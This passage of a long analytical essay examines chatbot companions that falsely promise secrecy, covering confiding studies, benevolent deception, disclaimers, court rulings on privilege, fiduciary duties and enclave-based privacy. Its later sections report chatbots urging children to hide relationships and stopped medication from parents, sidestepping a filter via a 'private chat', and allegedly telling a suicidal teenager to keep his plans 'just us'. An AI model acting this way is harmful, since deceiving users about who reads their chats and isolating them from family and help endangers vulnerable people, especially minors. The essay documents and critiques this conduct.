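The comfort defence starts from the ordinary experience that talking about a worry often helps, but people hold back because they fear judgement or do not want to be a burden. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) tested whether confiding in a chatbot helps as much as confiding in a person. Ho describes the experiment in *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, published in Public Health Post.

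The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about either their feelings over some concern or their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a human. A human wrote all the replies, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to an emotional confession. People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than people who talked about their schedule. They benefited equally, and disclosed just as much, whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a human.

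*Replika in the Metaverse*, a later article on the companion app, gives the sample as 98 people, which is small for showing that two benefits are equal. Each benefit is a difference between two group averages, so comparing the benefits combines the sampling error of four groups of about 25. A rough calculation (2.8 × √(4/24.5) ≈ 1.1) suggests that the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between the benefits only if it exceeded one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. Psychologists would call a difference that size very large. Confiding in a person could have been noticeably better than confiding in a chatbot without the experiment detecting it.

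Ho mentions other limits. The benefits were immediate, participants in such studies are usually undergraduates, and later work by the same group found conversations in which a chatbot partner was more distracting and ultimately worse than a human one. The result also depends on the assumption that a chatbot could reply as well as a human.

That last assumption looks much safer now. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, using a text version of a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Participants received replies that either humans or a language model had written in advance. In the more emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled the model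 as human. The advantage apparently came from the model's greater self-disclosure, which was presumably invented, since a language model has no personal life to disclose.

*Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people published in 2024, varied whether the partner was a human or a chatbot and whether it showed high or low empathy. Participants reported similarly intimate disclosures to humans and chatbots. This agrees with Ho, Hancock and Miner's finding on how much people disclose. The 2024 sample was nearly three times as large as theirs, but the result relies on participants' self-ratings of intimacy.

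None of these researchers varied whether the partner promised secrecy. They changed the topic, the partner, the label or the amount of empathy, so any benefit they measured is not evidence that a false promise helps. Volunteers in university experiments also usually receive a consent form explaining how the researchers will protect their answers, so if the participants felt safe, a true promise may have been part of the reason.

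The 2018 experiment involved a deception similar to the one at issue here. Some participants thought they were confiding in a machine, but a person was reading every word. Their immediate benefit was as large as that of participants who correctly believed they had a human partner. A defender of comforting falsehoods could fairly cite this as evidence that a mistaken belief about the reader need not reduce the relief, but the mistake didn't increase it either.

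Secrecy may not be essential to feeling close to a chatbot. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots a model in which intimacy grows when a person discloses something and the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A chatbot can attempt all of this without mentioning who will see the conversation.

Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because they believe non-humans will not judge them, tease them or "turn the entire school or workplace against them". *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) concerns a related subject, people's comfort with a chatbot that seems not to remember them. A chatbot can honestly offer much of the comfort Campos-Castillo describes, because it can truthfully tell a frightened user that it has no friends in their office and will not gossip there.

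Evidence on longer relationships is more mixed. *Replika in the Metaverse* summarises interviews with 18 Replika users whose conversations grew from superficial to emotionally searching as their trust increased. It also describes a study of 14 existing users that identified possible therapeutic uses for such chatbots, along with risks of addiction and harm to real intimate relationships. Samples this small can show that such benefits and harms occur, but not how often.

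### Deception for the user's good

A designer could accept that confiding helps even without a false promise of secrecy and still defend the promise by arguing that some lies benefit the people who hear them. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) gave this idea its name in interface research, defining benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They found deception throughout their field, even though designers often say that good design is honest, and argued that the stigma around deception had led researchers to study only the malicious kind.

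Adar's interest began with the telephone exchanges of the 1960s. When the switching hardware misdialled, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number, and most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and tried again. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* also describes a fake bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf. Residents with dementia who set out for a home they no longer have sit there waiting for a bus until someone gently invites them back inside.

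In VICE's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar's clearest case is a robot that helps patients recover the use of an arm. A patient moved her arm 10 degrees yesterday and thinks that is her limit. Today the robot reports 9 degrees when she has reached 10, so she tries harder and gets to 11.

Adar was trying to distinguish deception that benefits the user from deception that benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. Pacific Standard's examples of the harmful kind include Facebook's privacy settings, whose confusing language, according to critics, tricked people into sharing more than they intended. A false promise of secrecy can do this more directly.

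The operator's gain does not disqualify the promise under the 2013 definition, which allows the developer to benefit too. But the promise carries more risk than the robot's white lie. The robot's lie helps the patient move her arm, as she wants to, and she loses little if she discovers it. Someone who confides because of a false assurance feels better because she does not know about a risk she is still running. She might have accepted that risk knowingly, but the lie takes the decision away from her, and she can't take her words back afterwards.

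Adar told VICE that it would be "ethically questionable" for a company to decide without permission what sort of person its users should be and lie to them accordingly. He said a lie that serves a goal the user has chosen is "probably more ethically okay". He considers honesty and transparency generally the best option, partly because users may discover the lie and stop trusting the technology.

A user who gives permission, however, knows to expect lies. Adar told VICE that such a person might recognise the lie and choose to "pretend it's the truth", which describes role-play well. So if the comfort defence requires the user's consent, it becomes the fiction defence and holds only for users who know they are being lied to.

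### What labels and reminders change

Experiments on labels test how much it matters that people know they are talking to a chatbot. The results differ, partly because researchers have measured different things. Kleinert and colleagues found that the language model lost its advantage in closeness when people knew what it was. PsyPost reports a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, and felt more comfortable with it, even when they suspected it was a bot. One of the researchers said the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude". Ho, Hancock and Miner found no difference in disclosure between a human partner and a chatbot, and neither did *Digital Confessions*. An "AI" label may therefore make a chatbot seem less warm while leaving people about as willing to confide in it.

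*CompanionSim* (2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, which is confidence that a chatbot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on feeling. In its US sample, a chatbot's statement that it was an AI lowered cognitive trust and made people like it less. The researchers did not report a similar drop in affective trust. Responses that dismissed the user's feelings lowered both kinds of trust. If this holds outside the study, a disclaimer may be more likely to make people doubt a companion's advice than to weaken their bond with it.

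Research on other kinds of chatbot is also mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), which is mainly about AI opponents in games, reviews work showing that customers did not necessarily find a service agent less helpful once they knew it was a chatbot. People with more experience of AI often ignored disclaimers. In other studies, disclaimers made people more cautious and stopped them from relying too heavily on the system.

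These experiments mostly tested the label "AI", whereas Character.AI relies on the label "fiction". The fiction label is harder to apply, because a user has to discount every sentence, including sincere, good answers. A fixed notice seems unlikely to keep her doing that through hundreds of messages when the "AI" label has such uneven effects.

Some American states now require chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued against relying on such reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises. Their main point is that users already know this. Since people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human, a reminder could encourage them to disclose more, and disclosure tends to deepen attachment. For an isolated person, hearing again that their one source of support is not human may make the isolation worse.

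The two researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion is "not reachable in this reality" could encourage thoughts of leaving this reality to join it. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. That message doesn't show that a reminder would produce such a wish. The paper's argument is based on related research, not a trial of reminders, and both researchers want studies of when reminders help and when a service should pause them. They also think reminders are less dangerous in conversations that involve little emotion.

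Their argument partly helps Character.AI. If users already know that the characters are artificial, the company has not fooled them about that. But the same research describes people who confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine. For them, a notice that the character is not a real person confirms the belief that led them to confide.

### A label about the speaker

A user who reads the disclaimer "This is not a real person" learns that no person is writing the replies, but not who receives her messages. A notice can tell her that in one sentence, though she may dislike what she learns. Google's *Chat AI Privacy Hub* tells users that "human reviewers may read, annotate, and process your conversations".

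The notice about the character may even mislead her. Someone who reads that no real person is in the conversation could reasonably conclude that no real person will see it. No experiment described here tested whether people draw that conclusion, though it fits Campos-Castillo's account of why people open up to machines.

Applying the fiction label to the promise itself does not help much either. A careful user who hears "That's a promise" and treats it as fiction, as instructed, knows not to rely on it. But she is no closer than before she asked to knowing whether the company keeps the chat for a day or for years, or whether anyone reads it.

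People who play make-believe together can usually step outside it. A child at a pretend tea party who asks whether the cake is really poisoned gets a real answer. In the US PIRG test, all five Character.AI characters stayed in role when the researcher asked about sharing the conversation. The question was about the real world, and the service gave the user no sign that the answers were part of the story.

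The bankruptcy has shown that much of the material was never fiction. The Consumer Federation of America told the judge in a letter dated 12 November 2026 that users' chats may include medical conditions, money worries, family conflicts, religious views and sexual orientation, along with uploaded photos, videos or voice recordings. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Federation's statement that people often gave these details "in a conversational, unguarded manner". The Federation campaigns against the company and had a strong reason to stress the most sensitive material. Still, if the chats contained only stories, their sale would raise few questions about privacy.

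The fiction defence holds for an adult who chooses a plainly invented character and stays within the fiction. It also holds for many exclusivity cues. When a sea captain character says that nobody has ever understood him so well, he makes no claim about how anyone's records are handled, and a user who enjoys the line loses nothing. The defence weakens the more the character resembles a service that people use in earnest, and it fails when the user sincerely asks who will see what she writes.

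Supporters of the comfort defence can claim that people benefit from confiding in something they believe to be a machine, and that a badly timed warning might hurt some of them. To show that a false promise of secrecy adds to the benefit, they would need a trial that compared it with a truthful reassurance, such as "I won't judge you, and the company stores this chat for 30 days", and followed people long enough to measure both the relief and the harm from any exposure. Some participants would probably say less after hearing the truthful version, which would be a loss for those with nobody else to tell.

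## The case for making the promise true

Some people will confide in a chatbot no matter what it tells them about storage. Christakis argues that warning them not to share sensitive information, while the product keeps inviting them to, risks shifting responsibility onto them. On this view, the operator should leave the promise of secrecy in place and change how it handles what people say so that the promise is true.

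Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The operator would not train on these chats or use them for adverts, would keep them apart from the memory that personalises other conversations, and would store them only briefly. Very few staff could read them, and encryption would enforce that limit. He calls this a move from promise-based to constraint-based privacy. He thinks it could work at scale, but says his recommendations still need testing.

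A sealed mode protects users mainly from the operator and its staff. Users might also want legal privilege, which is meant to protect them from a prosecutor or an opponent in a divorce, and a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company that reads a chat legitimately from exploiting it.

### Privilege, and what courts have ruled

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Theo Von that it was "screwed up" that conversations with an AI lack the legal protection of conversations with a human adviser. He also posted that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", according to Creative Collaboration's *Health chatbots could pave the way for 'AI privilege' in court* (2026). The argument is that people bring the same troubles to chatbots as to professionals, so the law should give both conversations the same protection.

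In August 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked a judge to dismiss a user's privacy suit, arguing that she had consented to terms "which expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. Altman was describing what the law should be, not OpenAI's current terms. But privilege protects only confidential communications, so every such clause makes a privilege harder to win.

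In February 2026, a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner had been charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million and had used Claude to work out his defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home. Rakoff believed he was the first judge in the country to decide whether privilege covered such material.

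Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are made for the purpose of legal advice and that both intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that was enough to settle the matter. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Their purpose was less clear. Heppner meant to take the results to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude for legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. If the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might have counted as their agent. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards, and by typing what his lawyers had told him into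 Claude, he had waived any privilege in it.

The opinion mentions no promise of secrecy from Claude. A promise would probably not have helped Heppner, because the words must actually stay confidential and the written policy allowed the company to disclose them.

Heppner also relied on work product, a separate rule that stops one side in a lawsuit from demanding material the other side prepared for the case. Rakoff rejected this too, reasoning that the rule protects lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had acted alone. Several other judges have since read the rule more broadly.

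On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, magistrate judge Patti (2026) refused to let a company see how Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, had used AI tools in her lawsuit against it, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Patti held that people who represent themselves can claim work product protection, and that they don't lose it by typing the protected material into ChatGPT. A litigant loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, whereas a client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider. Patti added that chatbots are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

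The same order required Warner to sign releases for her medical and mental-health records, including those of two therapists, though her ChatGPT history stayed private. This complicates the idea that a chat would be safe if the law treated it like a talk with a doctor.

A Massachusetts trial court started from nearly the same premise as Patti but reached the opposite result. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court reasoned that "AI is a tool not a person", so nothing ChatGPT produced could reveal a lawyer's thinking. The court compared the case to Heppner's.

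Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, disagreed most fully with Rakoff. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, decided in March, she held that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party, whether or not a lawyer is involved. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because he had acted without his lawyer, whereas Archie Morgan represented himself. Braswell also thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from a chatbot. She wrote that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and nobody supposes that people give up all privacy by using Gmail. She added that chatbots "simulate empathy" and "foster trust", and that people often confide in them without appreciating what happens to the information.

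Rakoff treated the privacy policy as notice that the chat was not confidential, while Braswell gave more weight to how the product behaves. Her account better fits what users experience, but it carries less legal force. Clio, a legal software company, describes her remarks on privacy as dicta, meaning the decision did not depend on them. She also ordered Morgan to name the AI tool he had used, and barred the parties from putting confidential case documents into any AI tool unless a contract prohibited the provider from storing them.

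In June two state courts followed Braswell's lead. In *Tate Group*, the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company principal who had a lawyer. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and the court saw no waiver because an opponent was unlikely to obtain the chats. The judge still ordered disclosure of the case documents entered into ChatGPT, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). A day later, in *Assini v Hayward*, the New York judge Fischer (2026) found Braswell's reasoning persuasive and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and answers.

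None of these judges created the privilege Altman wants. Work-product protection covers preparation for litigation, so it would not protect a man who tells ChatGPT that he has lost his job and hidden it from his wife. A court can also override it if an opponent shows a substantial need, and Spencer Fane notes that it may not cover an expert witness's prompts. In May, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to produce such prompts, though that order was on hold in July pending review. All of these decisions are trial-level, so other judges can decline to follow them.

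### Who a chatbot privilege would protect

The law professor Robbins opposes any privilege for conversations with AI in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay Rakoff quoted. Robbins argues that courts protect relationships rather than functions. Nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, for example, though they do some of an accountant's work. A lawyer or therapist owes an enforceable duty of secrecy and can lose a licence for breaking it. A chatbot has no licence, and the company behind it can rewrite its terms.

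The claim that people will confide in chatbots regardless of what they are told about secrecy also weakens the usual argument for privilege. The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) largely because treatment depends on patients speaking freely, and they would not do so without the privilege. If chatbot users talk anyway, a privilege is not needed to encourage them, so Robbins calls the likely gain speculative. The case for privilege then has to rest on fairness to people who already confide, including those who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist. Robbins accepts that concern but would address it with other laws.

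His larger objection is that a privilege would mainly protect the companies. Regulators need to see a model's replies to users to judge whether it is safe, and a blanket privilege would keep those records from them. A company could also advertise a "confidential therapist" without building any safeguards. The interests of users and operators already overlap in court. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI cited its users' privacy to resist a demand for 20 million chat logs in a copyright case. OpenAI lost that dispute in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but a privilege would have given it a much stronger argument.

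How strong this objection is depends on who holds the privilege. Clients and patients hold the privilege with their lawyers and therapists, and can waive it. If users held a chatbot privilege, an operator could not use it to hide a transcript from a user who was suing. It would still obstruct a regulator who needed thousands of users' chats, because each user would have to waive the privilege. A legislature could write an exception for regulators, but the privilege would then be close to the ordinary confidentiality statute that Robbins prefers.

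That statute would limit what operators may store and reuse, require independent audits, and allow disclosure in emergencies under a judge's supervision. Robbins would also have regulators penalise companies for misleading claims that a chat is "privileged" or "confidential". These rules would restrict how operators themselves use a conversation, whereas privilege only restrains people who want to use it as evidence. An operator could honour privilege and still train on the chat, show it to contractors and use it to choose adverts.

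### Making the operator loyal

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law should treat some digital companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interest of the people who depend on them. Balkin argued that online companies resemble these professionals because they know a great deal about their users, reveal little about themselves, and ask to be trusted. He concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be lighter than a doctor's, and a company could still make money from data, including through adverts, as long as it did not betray the trust it had invited.

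No general American law imposes such a duty on chatbots. Christakis cites the privacy researcher Jennifer King, who told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model.

Balkin's proposal would cover conduct by companion apps that rules about false statements miss. If a user told her companion that she dreads weekends alone, the company could use that fact to keep the conversation coherent, but not to time a subscription offer for Friday evening. If the companion told her "nobody else understands you" just as she tried to close her account, that might breach the duty even though nobody could prove the sentence false. Balkin also wanted the obligations to pass to anyone who receives the data, so a buyer of Character.AI's chat histories would have taken on the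 duty too.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They mainly argued that a duty of loyalty to users conflicts with the business. Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and a company like Facebook earns more when users spend more time on the service and reveal more about themselves, whereas a doctor's income does not depend on constantly watching patients. Courts that enforced loyalty to users strictly would have to forbid the company's main source of income, while loose enforcement would give the company a reputation for trustworthiness and change very little. Khan and Pozen preferred to target the business model directly, for instance through competition law or limits on targeted advertising.

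Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first. That answers the point about shareholders reasonably well, but it leaves the conflict over revenue unresolved. A companion app funded by subscriptions has less reason than Facebook to use people's disclosures for advertising, but it loses money whenever a lonely customer finds friends and cancels. Khan and Pozen's approach would set flat rules for the app, such as bans on adverts drawn from chats and on the sale of transcripts. A regulator could check compliance without deciding what loyalty to a lonely person requires.

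Under either approach, the company may still read the conversation. A lawyer also reads a client's letters, and the client is protected by limits on what the lawyer may do with them.

### Keeping the text out of reach

Engineers can try to remove the need for trust by limiting where readable text exists. The simplest way is to run the model on the user's device. The phone or laptop stores the model and generates replies itself, so nothing has to cross the network. A user can roughly test this by checking whether the chatbot still works with the connection switched off. Apple's recent phones include a small language model that runs this way. Anyone who can unlock the phone can still read the chat, as can malicious software or someone with access to an unprotected backup. The app could also upload the text later. Small models are weaker than the large ones in data centres, and an operator that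 never sees a chat cannot act on signs of danger in it.

A personal agent that works with files on a user's own device can look local to the user even when a model elsewhere reads those files. In December 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Tillman had given a desktop workspace in Codex, a program tied to his ChatGPT account, access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

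Under a zero-retention agreement, the user's message still goes to the operator's server. The server decrypts it, holds it in working memory while the model generates a reply, sends the reply, and writes neither to a permanent log. OpenAI offers such terms to approved businesses that build products on its models. Proton makes a similar promise to consumers who use its chatbot Lumo, and encrypts their saved history so that only they can open it. In both cases the messages are briefly readable on a server, so the operator could start recording them, by choice or under a court order, and users would see no difference on the screen.

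A companion app adds another company that handles the user's messages. If the app's maker rents a model under a zero-retention agreement, the model's provider discards the text, but the app's maker may keep all of it, perhaps to give the companion a memory. The claim that "the AI provider stores nothing" could then be true even though the service keeps every conversation.

A hardware enclave is meant to make even the momentary reading impossible for the operator. It is a sealed area of a computer whose processor encrypts the memory, so that the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. A private chat with a model inside one works roughly as follows:

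1. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the software loaded into it. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can unlock it.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, using a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip.
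4. The user's app checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the operator has published.
5. If both checks succeed, the app locks the message with the public key and sends it. The enclave unlocks it, runs the model and encrypts the reply for the user's device.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. They prove that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software and that this software controls the key. They do not prove that the software is harmless, because a program that forwards every message to the marketing department also has a fingerprint. An independent reviewer has to read the published code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. The app, which usually comes from the same operator, also has to repeat the check whenever the software changes.

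Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies these principles on Apple's own server chips. It handles requests too large for the phone's own model. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the phone sends a request only to servers running software listed in a public log. Another company relays the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer that runs its models in enclaves and leaves the keys to saved chats with the user.

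These systems reduce the number of people who could see the text, but some still can. Anyone holding the user's unlocked phone can read it, and if the chatbot searches the web, the search query leaves the enclave. The chip's protections can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server chips. By attaching a device costing under $1,000 to the memory, they extracted secret keys and could forge attestations, which would let a server pass the check while running any software. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an outsider would struggle to get but whoever runs the data centre already has.

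### Texas against WhatsApp

A dispute over WhatsApp shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's claim that it cannot read users' messages. WhatsApp says that it uses end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone locks a message and only the recipient's can unlock it. In a suit filed on 21 May 2026, Texas alleges that Meta has access to the supposedly private messages of 3 billion users. It also accuses Mark Zuckerberg of lying to the Senate in 2018, when he said that Facebook's systems did not see the content of WhatsApp messages. Meta replied that WhatsApp cannot access people's encrypted communications and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026).

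An investigator at the US Commerce Department had already reached the same view as Texas. Early in 2026 he told other federal officials of his preliminary conclusion that Meta stores WhatsApp messages and can view them, with "no limit" on the type of message. The department closed the investigation soon afterwards, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that senior agency leaders had ordered the closure. These events are a reason to look further, but they are weak evidence that the allegation is true, because the conclusion was preliminary and closing the investigation neither confirmed nor refuted it.

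Texas could still be right even if the encryption is sound, because the app has to show each message in readable form and could send a copy elsewhere. Researchers can examine the app's code and watch what it transmits, so copying everyone's messages this way would be hard to hide. They cannot inspect Meta's servers in the same way. Checking a chatbot is harder because one end of the conversation is normally the operator's own server. Unlike a spokesperson's denial, attestation gives outsiders something to check on that server.

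### Sentences that would be true

Each arrangement would support a different sentence, and most of them are longer and less soothing than "this stays between us".

| Arrangement | What the chatbot could truthfully say | Who could still read the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Work product, where courts extend it to chatbots | "If you are using me to prepare a lawsuit, your opponent usually can't demand this." | The operator, its reviewers and contractors |
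| A privilege held by the user | "Courts generally can't make anyone reveal this without your consent." | The operator, its reviewers and contractors |
| A legal duty of loyalty | "The company can read this but must not use it against you." | The operator, within the limits of the duty |
| A model on the device, with no uploads | "What you type stays on this phone." | Anyone who gets into the phone or its backups |
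| Zero retention by every company involved | "Our servers process your words and keep no copy." | The operator, while the model is replying |
| An attested enclave running inspected software | "The company that runs me has no ordinary way to read this." | Anyone who breaks the chip or gets into the user's device |

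## The case that secrecy itself endangers users

A chatbot that runs in an enclave or on the user's own device could truthfully tell a 14-year-old that nobody else will read the conversation. Child-safety groups and some clinicians would still worry, because they believe exclusivity cues and secrecy requests do harm even if nothing leaks, by cutting a person off from people who could help.

### How a secret isolates the person who keeps it

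If a chatbot tells a girl that nobody else understands her, she starts to see her mother and her friends as worse people to confide in. She takes her next worry to the chatbot first, and the people around her know a little less about her. If it then asks her to keep something from them, they may lose the chance to notice that anything is wrong. Chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, and nobody else hears this one's advice, so nobody challenges it.

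Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician and media researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that AI companions are always on the user's side and undermine other relationships by encouraging behaviour such as lying to parents. Her comments appear in ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a September 2025 study of Character.AI. Children learn from friction with other people, such as when a joke falls flat. A good therapist or mentor offers a teenager new ways to think about a feeling, whereas a chatbot that mirrors the feeling can reinforce it.

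Adults who groom children for abuse rely on secrecy too. Typically the adult praises the child, calls the relationship special, says others would not understand it, and asks the child to keep a small secret before a larger one. Secrecy prevents parents and teachers from recognising what is happening and stopping it. It can also make the child feel complicit, so speaking up gets harder with each secret.

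A chatbot can produce the same lines without a groomer's aims. It is probably repeating a pattern from its training text, and it cannot meet the child. Its operator benefits when users stay longer, but that alone doesn't show that the operator wants them to hide anything. The comparison to grooming is more convincing from the child's side, because she trusts a figure who seems older and no one else knows about the relationship.

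Researchers have not measured how much isolation such cues cause. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found little evidence of a general causal link between chatbots' design and emotional harm, but growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with such harm. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, which could easily miss a teenager withdrawing from her family over several months. The case therefore rests largely on clinical judgement, test conversations and the chat logs of people who came to harm.

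### Fifty hours on children's accounts

ParentsTogether Action ran its study with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. They registered four of the children at their own ages. They registered 12-year-old Olivia as 13, the youngest age the service accepted, but told each character she was 12.

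For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that might appeal to that child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped 24 characters that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies, and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each. The conversations totaled about 50 hours.

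The researchers counted each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction, however many sentences it contained. They logged 669, or about one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies | Behaviour in the category that involves secrecy or isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Calling the relationship "special", suggesting privacy, encouraging the child to hide the relationship |
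| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Encouraging secrets or lies, undermining trust in parents and friends |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Threatening adults who tried to separate the child from the chatbot |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Telling a child how to hide from her parents that she had stopped her medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | None listed |

The groups did not count secrecy separately. The first two categories, which list most of these behaviours, total 469. They also include flirting, excessive praise and claims to be human, so the number of secrecy requests could be far lower.

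In the transcripts, an art teacher character, aged 34, offered Olivia help with her drawing if she promised not to tell her classmates. He later swore her to secrecy and confessed to romantic thoughts about someone at the school, who turned out to be Olivia. An 18-year-old boyfriend character suggested that River, 14, keep their relationship secret and said River's parents "won't suspect a thing." A Star Wars character encouraged Emma, 13, to stop taking her prescribed antidepressant and coached her on hiding this from her parents, who were best placed to notice if she became ill again.

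In another conversation, Character.AI's filter blocked a message from a 21-year-old artist character who was starting a sexual scene with Olivia. The character then pressed her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. The study compares this to a predator who meets a child on a public app and moves the conversation somewhere less supervised.

In some examples, the tester brought up secrecy first. The researcher playing 14-year-old Amir proposed sneaking a phone into school, and a superhero character explained how to do it discreetly. The researcher also suggested that a homework character pose as a school friend when it texted, so that Amir's parents would not worry, and the character agreed. Here the chatbots went along with a child's secret, which is a lesser fault than proposing one. The study's categories cover "suggesting, supporting, or encouraging" secrets,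 so the totals include both.

Adult testers also know what they are looking for. These researchers based their child personas partly on documented cases, chose several characters with an obvious romantic premise, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to test the response. A real 13-year-old might have left out of boredom or alarm, or might have gone further than the testers did. The rate of one harmful reply every few minutes therefore applies to these conversations, not to children's ordinary use. The study also doesn't report the total number of replies, so readers cannot convert the 669 into a percentage.

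Both groups wanted Character.AI limited to adults, but they published the full transcripts, so readers can check their judgements. The study shows that the service sent these messages to users who were registered as minors and had stated their age, but not whether a child would have obeyed. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

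Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family.

According to the complaint, Adam once said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and said that it had seen everything and was still his friend. In March, after a suicide attempt, Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew, and it thanked him for his trust. Days later he described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

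Within minutes, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. It proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you", offered to help him think about whom he might tell, and added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us." If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, Adam was close to asking for someone to discover his plans, and ChatGPT's reply helped him keep them secret.

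The words "just us" were accurate about his family, but the complaint says that OpenAI's moderation system analysed every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but rated his final photograph, which showed preparations for his death, at zero. The parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation or started any emergency procedure. On their account, the secrecy shut out his mother while OpenAI's systems recorded the crisis.

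In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It filed the transcripts under seal, and in December said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

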